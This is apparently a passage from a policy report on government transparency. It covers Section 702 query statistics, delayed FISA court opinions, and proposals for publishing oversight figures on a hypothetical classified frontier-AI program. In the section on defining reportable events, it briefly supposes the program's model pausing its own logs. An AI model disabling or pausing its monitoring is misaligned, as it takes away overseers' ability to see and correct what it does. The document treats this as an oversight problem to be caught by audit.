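ODNI's thirteenth *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is much more detailed. Most of its figures concern Section 702, a law that let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The estimated number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025. By its own count, the FBI searched the collected messages for information about Americans 57,094 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025.

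The 2024 figure was incomplete, though an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025) described it as a steep decrease. FBI agents had been using a filter that let them find people in contact with foreign targets and read those people's messages. The bureau did not treat this as searching, so it did not count these searches or follow the rules for them. The Justice Department discovered the filter in August 2024, and the FBI turned it off in early 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* concludes that the real totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. It also points out that the FBI now counts search terms rather than every search, so the figures cannot be compared directly with the 3.4 million the FBI reported for 2021.

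Both sides in Congress now cite these statistics in their arguments, but the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702.

### Opinions of the surveillance court

Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) describes how outsiders learned about the filter from a declassified court document. Since 2015 the government has had to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and a 2024 law set a deadline of 180 days. Officials met the deadline in 2025, releasing one opinion after 178 days and another after 180, with the most sensitive passages blacked out.

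The next year, the administration missed the 180-day statutory deadline to declassify a FISA court opinion. The court issued the opinion on March 17, 2026, and Wyden (2026) said it described "serious abuses" of Section 702. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked for its release within 15 days (Sen. Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026), but the administration did not comply. The 180 days ended on September 13 (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). In October, senators and rights groups accused the administration of breaking the law (Starks, *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, 2026), and on November 24 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion.

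Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but surveillance can continue under the court's March order for up to a year after it was issued, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Congress is deciding whether to revive the law, and its members can read the court's latest findings on it in a secure room, but the public cannot read them. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling, which might explain some caution, but the administration has given no detailed public reason for the delay. The deadline carries no penalty, so officials have faced little beyond criticism and a lawsuit for missing it.

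### Nuclear records and the interrogation summary

The Energy Department's openness policy shows how much a willing official can release. On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests, nearly a fifth of all US tests, along with figures on plutonium production. She also promised to open files on radiation experiments. The files helped the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, and the production figures helped outside scientists estimate how much bomb material existed. Warhead designs stayed secret, as did the size of the current stockpile until 2010.

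The policy depended on O'Leary and had opponents. After reviewers found nuclear weapons information in files that other agencies had already opened to the public, Congress passed a law in 1998 that slowed declassification across the government. Agencies had to check records page by page for such information unless they could certify that the records were highly unlikely to contain it. The checks delayed millions of pages that had nothing to do with weapons.

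In April 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 11 to 3 to seek declassification of the summary and findings of its study of CIA interrogation. It then spent months negotiating over redactions, mainly because the CIA wanted to remove even the pseudonyms used for its officers. The version published that December ran to about 525 pages, or 8% of the full study. It found that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of 119 prisoners. The next year Congress limited the CIA and other agencies to the interrogation methods in an Army manual, but exempted the FBI and other federal law enforcement bodies.

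The other 92% of the study is still secret. In 2016 an appeals court held that the full study belonged to Congress, so nobody could obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA's reply and the Republicans' objections came out on the same day as the summary, so readers could compare it with opposing accounts. But they can't check most of the summary's conclusions against the underlying cables.

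### Four objections to publishing more

As with the chemicals at Groom Lake, a rival might work out a secret by combining facts that are harmless separately. For the example program, a rival might infer the model's size from a yearly figure for computing power, the number of training runs and a satellite photograph of the building's cooling equipment. Broad totals carry less of this risk, as the budget shows. One official could review all the program's published figures together, and the agency could round or delay those that jointly reveal too much.

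Totals can also mislead people. In 2025 the NSA revealed the names of Americans in its reports to other agencies 24,487 times, nearly twice the 2024 figure. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure, but the total alone could lead a reader to suspect political spying. The FBI's method can exaggerate the number of searches about Americans, because if an agent runs 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the bureau counts all 50. Both problems are manageable because ODNI publishes its counting rules and corrects old figures. The missing filter searches were a worse problem because nobody outside could have detected the omission from the report.

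Agencies also tend to choose figures that flatter them. In March 2026, intelligence agencies' fact sheets cited a 98.9% compliance rate for FBI searches and left out the court's findings, according to VPNLab's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. A law that sets the reporting categories in advance makes selective reporting harder, particularly if someone outside the program has to sign the figures.

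Selective release for political purposes is harder to prevent. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, declassified documents about Russian interference in the 2016 election and accused Obama administration officials of a conspiracy. Democrats said the documents did not support the accusation. Readers could see only what she had chosen to release. A year later the director's office, by then under Jay Clayton, missed the deadline for the surveillance opinion.

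Section 307 of the Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615, is meant to make such choices easier to examine. The director would have to notify the intelligence committees and the head of the National Archives after using the director's own power to declassify information. Each intelligence agency would have to do the same after releasing a secret because the public interest outweighed the need to protect it. In its report, the Senate committee complains that it has historically not received timely notice, and it tells officials to send the notice immediately, with a copy of what they released.

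Committee staff could then ask for the documents that officials had left out. But the notice would come after the release, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. The notice also covers only decisions to disclose, so an official who withholds an embarrassing document would not have to report doing so.

### Michelle De Mooy's proposals for the frontier review

The same choice between fixed duties and official discretion arises in the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. The most detailed public proposal for opening it comes from Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and may keep its technical tests and findings classified. She objects to secrecy about the process, which she would open in several ways:

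- **Criteria.** The government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. A developer could then predict before the end of training whether its model would qualify.
- **Time limits.** A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.
- **Annual figures.** The public would learn how many models the government had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.
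- **Notice.** Officials would promptly announce any restriction and its basis.
- **Consequences.** If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. They would also keep a public log of waivers and extensions. Repeated failures would send the whole arrangement back to Congress for renewal.

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption strength, in bits, that required a license, but kept its methods for assessing products secret. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because companies can't measure a model's hacking skill as precisely as the length of an encryption key. De Mooy therefore treats any published number, such as the computing power used in training, as a first screen that officials would supplement with capability tests.

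Officials have a good reply to parts of this. So few companies build frontier models that even annual figures would reveal which company was involved. If the government reported six reviews and one 19-day restriction, everyone in the industry would know whose model had been restricted. Thieves would also learn from a prompt notice that an unreleased model was worth stealing, perhaps before the company had secured it. And because the framework is voluntary, a company that feared bad publicity might not submit its next model.

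This is a strong reason to delay notice about a model that few people know exists. It is a much weaker reason when the model is already on sale, because customers notice when it disappears, as they did when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. It is also a weak reason to withhold annual counts or broad criteria, since attackers already know that governments worry about models that can hack.

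Her proposals would not cover the example program, because its agency would never submit the model for release. Congress would have to impose similar duties on government developers separately.

### Whether state laws would reach classified work

California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The public would learn little about the example program from either law.

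States generally can't regulate a federal agency's own operations. They have more power over its contractors, but a company that sent California a classified incident report would commit a federal crime. California's law avoids much of the conflict through its exceptions for national security and the federal government's lawful activities. It also lets companies redact material to comply with federal law.

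The law could still help a little. A company that redacts its published documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. The company's framework for its public models would also remain available, so readers could learn how it normally protects its logs, though not whether it did so for the agency.

### An annual safety report for the example program

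The agency could publish a report of perhaps ten pages each spring, using the headings below. Congress should set the headings, because managers would otherwise be tempted to drop one after a bad year.

| Heading | What it would contain | How precise | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | What the model is for and which laws apply | Exact text | The agency's top lawyer |
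| Spending | Money spent, and the expected total | Range, to the nearest $1 billion | The agency's finance chief |
| Computing power | The scale of the largest training run | Range, one year late | Outside evaluators |
| Required tests | Number passed, failed, waived and not yet run | Exact | Outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Number by type and severity | Exact, at least three months late | Inspector general |
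| Notice to Congress | Longest delay between discovery and notice | Exact, in days | Inspector general |
| Access | Requests from evaluators and auditors that managers refused or answered late | Exact | The people who made the requests |
| Staff complaints | Safety complaints and findings of reprisal | Range, such as "one to four" | Inspector general |
| Declassification | Safety records released and still overdue | Exact | The Information Security Oversight Office |
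| Corrections | Errors in earlier reports, with reasons | Exact | Whoever certified the original figure |

The number of staff complaints needs to be reported as a range because a small exact number could help managers identify who complained. The three-month delay in publishing incident figures gives engineers time to fix a weakness and makes it harder for a spy to match a figure to a particular day.

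The report must also define its terms before counting begins. The FBI left an unknown number of searches out of its count because it did not consider its filter a search tool. The example program's managers might likewise decide that a model that pauses its logs for a minute has not "disabled" them. The inspector general should therefore check a sample of events that managers decided not to count.

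Suppose the program reports two serious incidents in 2027 and nine in 2028. The model may have become more dangerous, or engineers may have noticed more incidents because they moved the logs to separate hardware. The program should also report when it changed its monitoring and how many hours the model ran each year. If running time had tripled, incidents per hour would have risen by half, although the count more than quadrupled.

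Missing the deadline should also carry a penalty. If the report were 30 days late, the inspector general could publish a one-sentence notice, and the agency could withhold the program's next payment until the report was published. Managers waiting for $1.2 billion to deploy the model would then have a good reason to finish the ten-page report.

None of this can be done openly if the government denies that the program exists. In that case, the director of national intelligence could publish one report on all secret programs that train frontier models, giving figures as ranges that start at zero so readers couldn't tell whether there were any. Each program should still write its own unclassified report every year, have it certified and send it to the intelligence committees. The agency could then publish all of the program's reports on the day it acknowledged the program, without waiting 25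 years.
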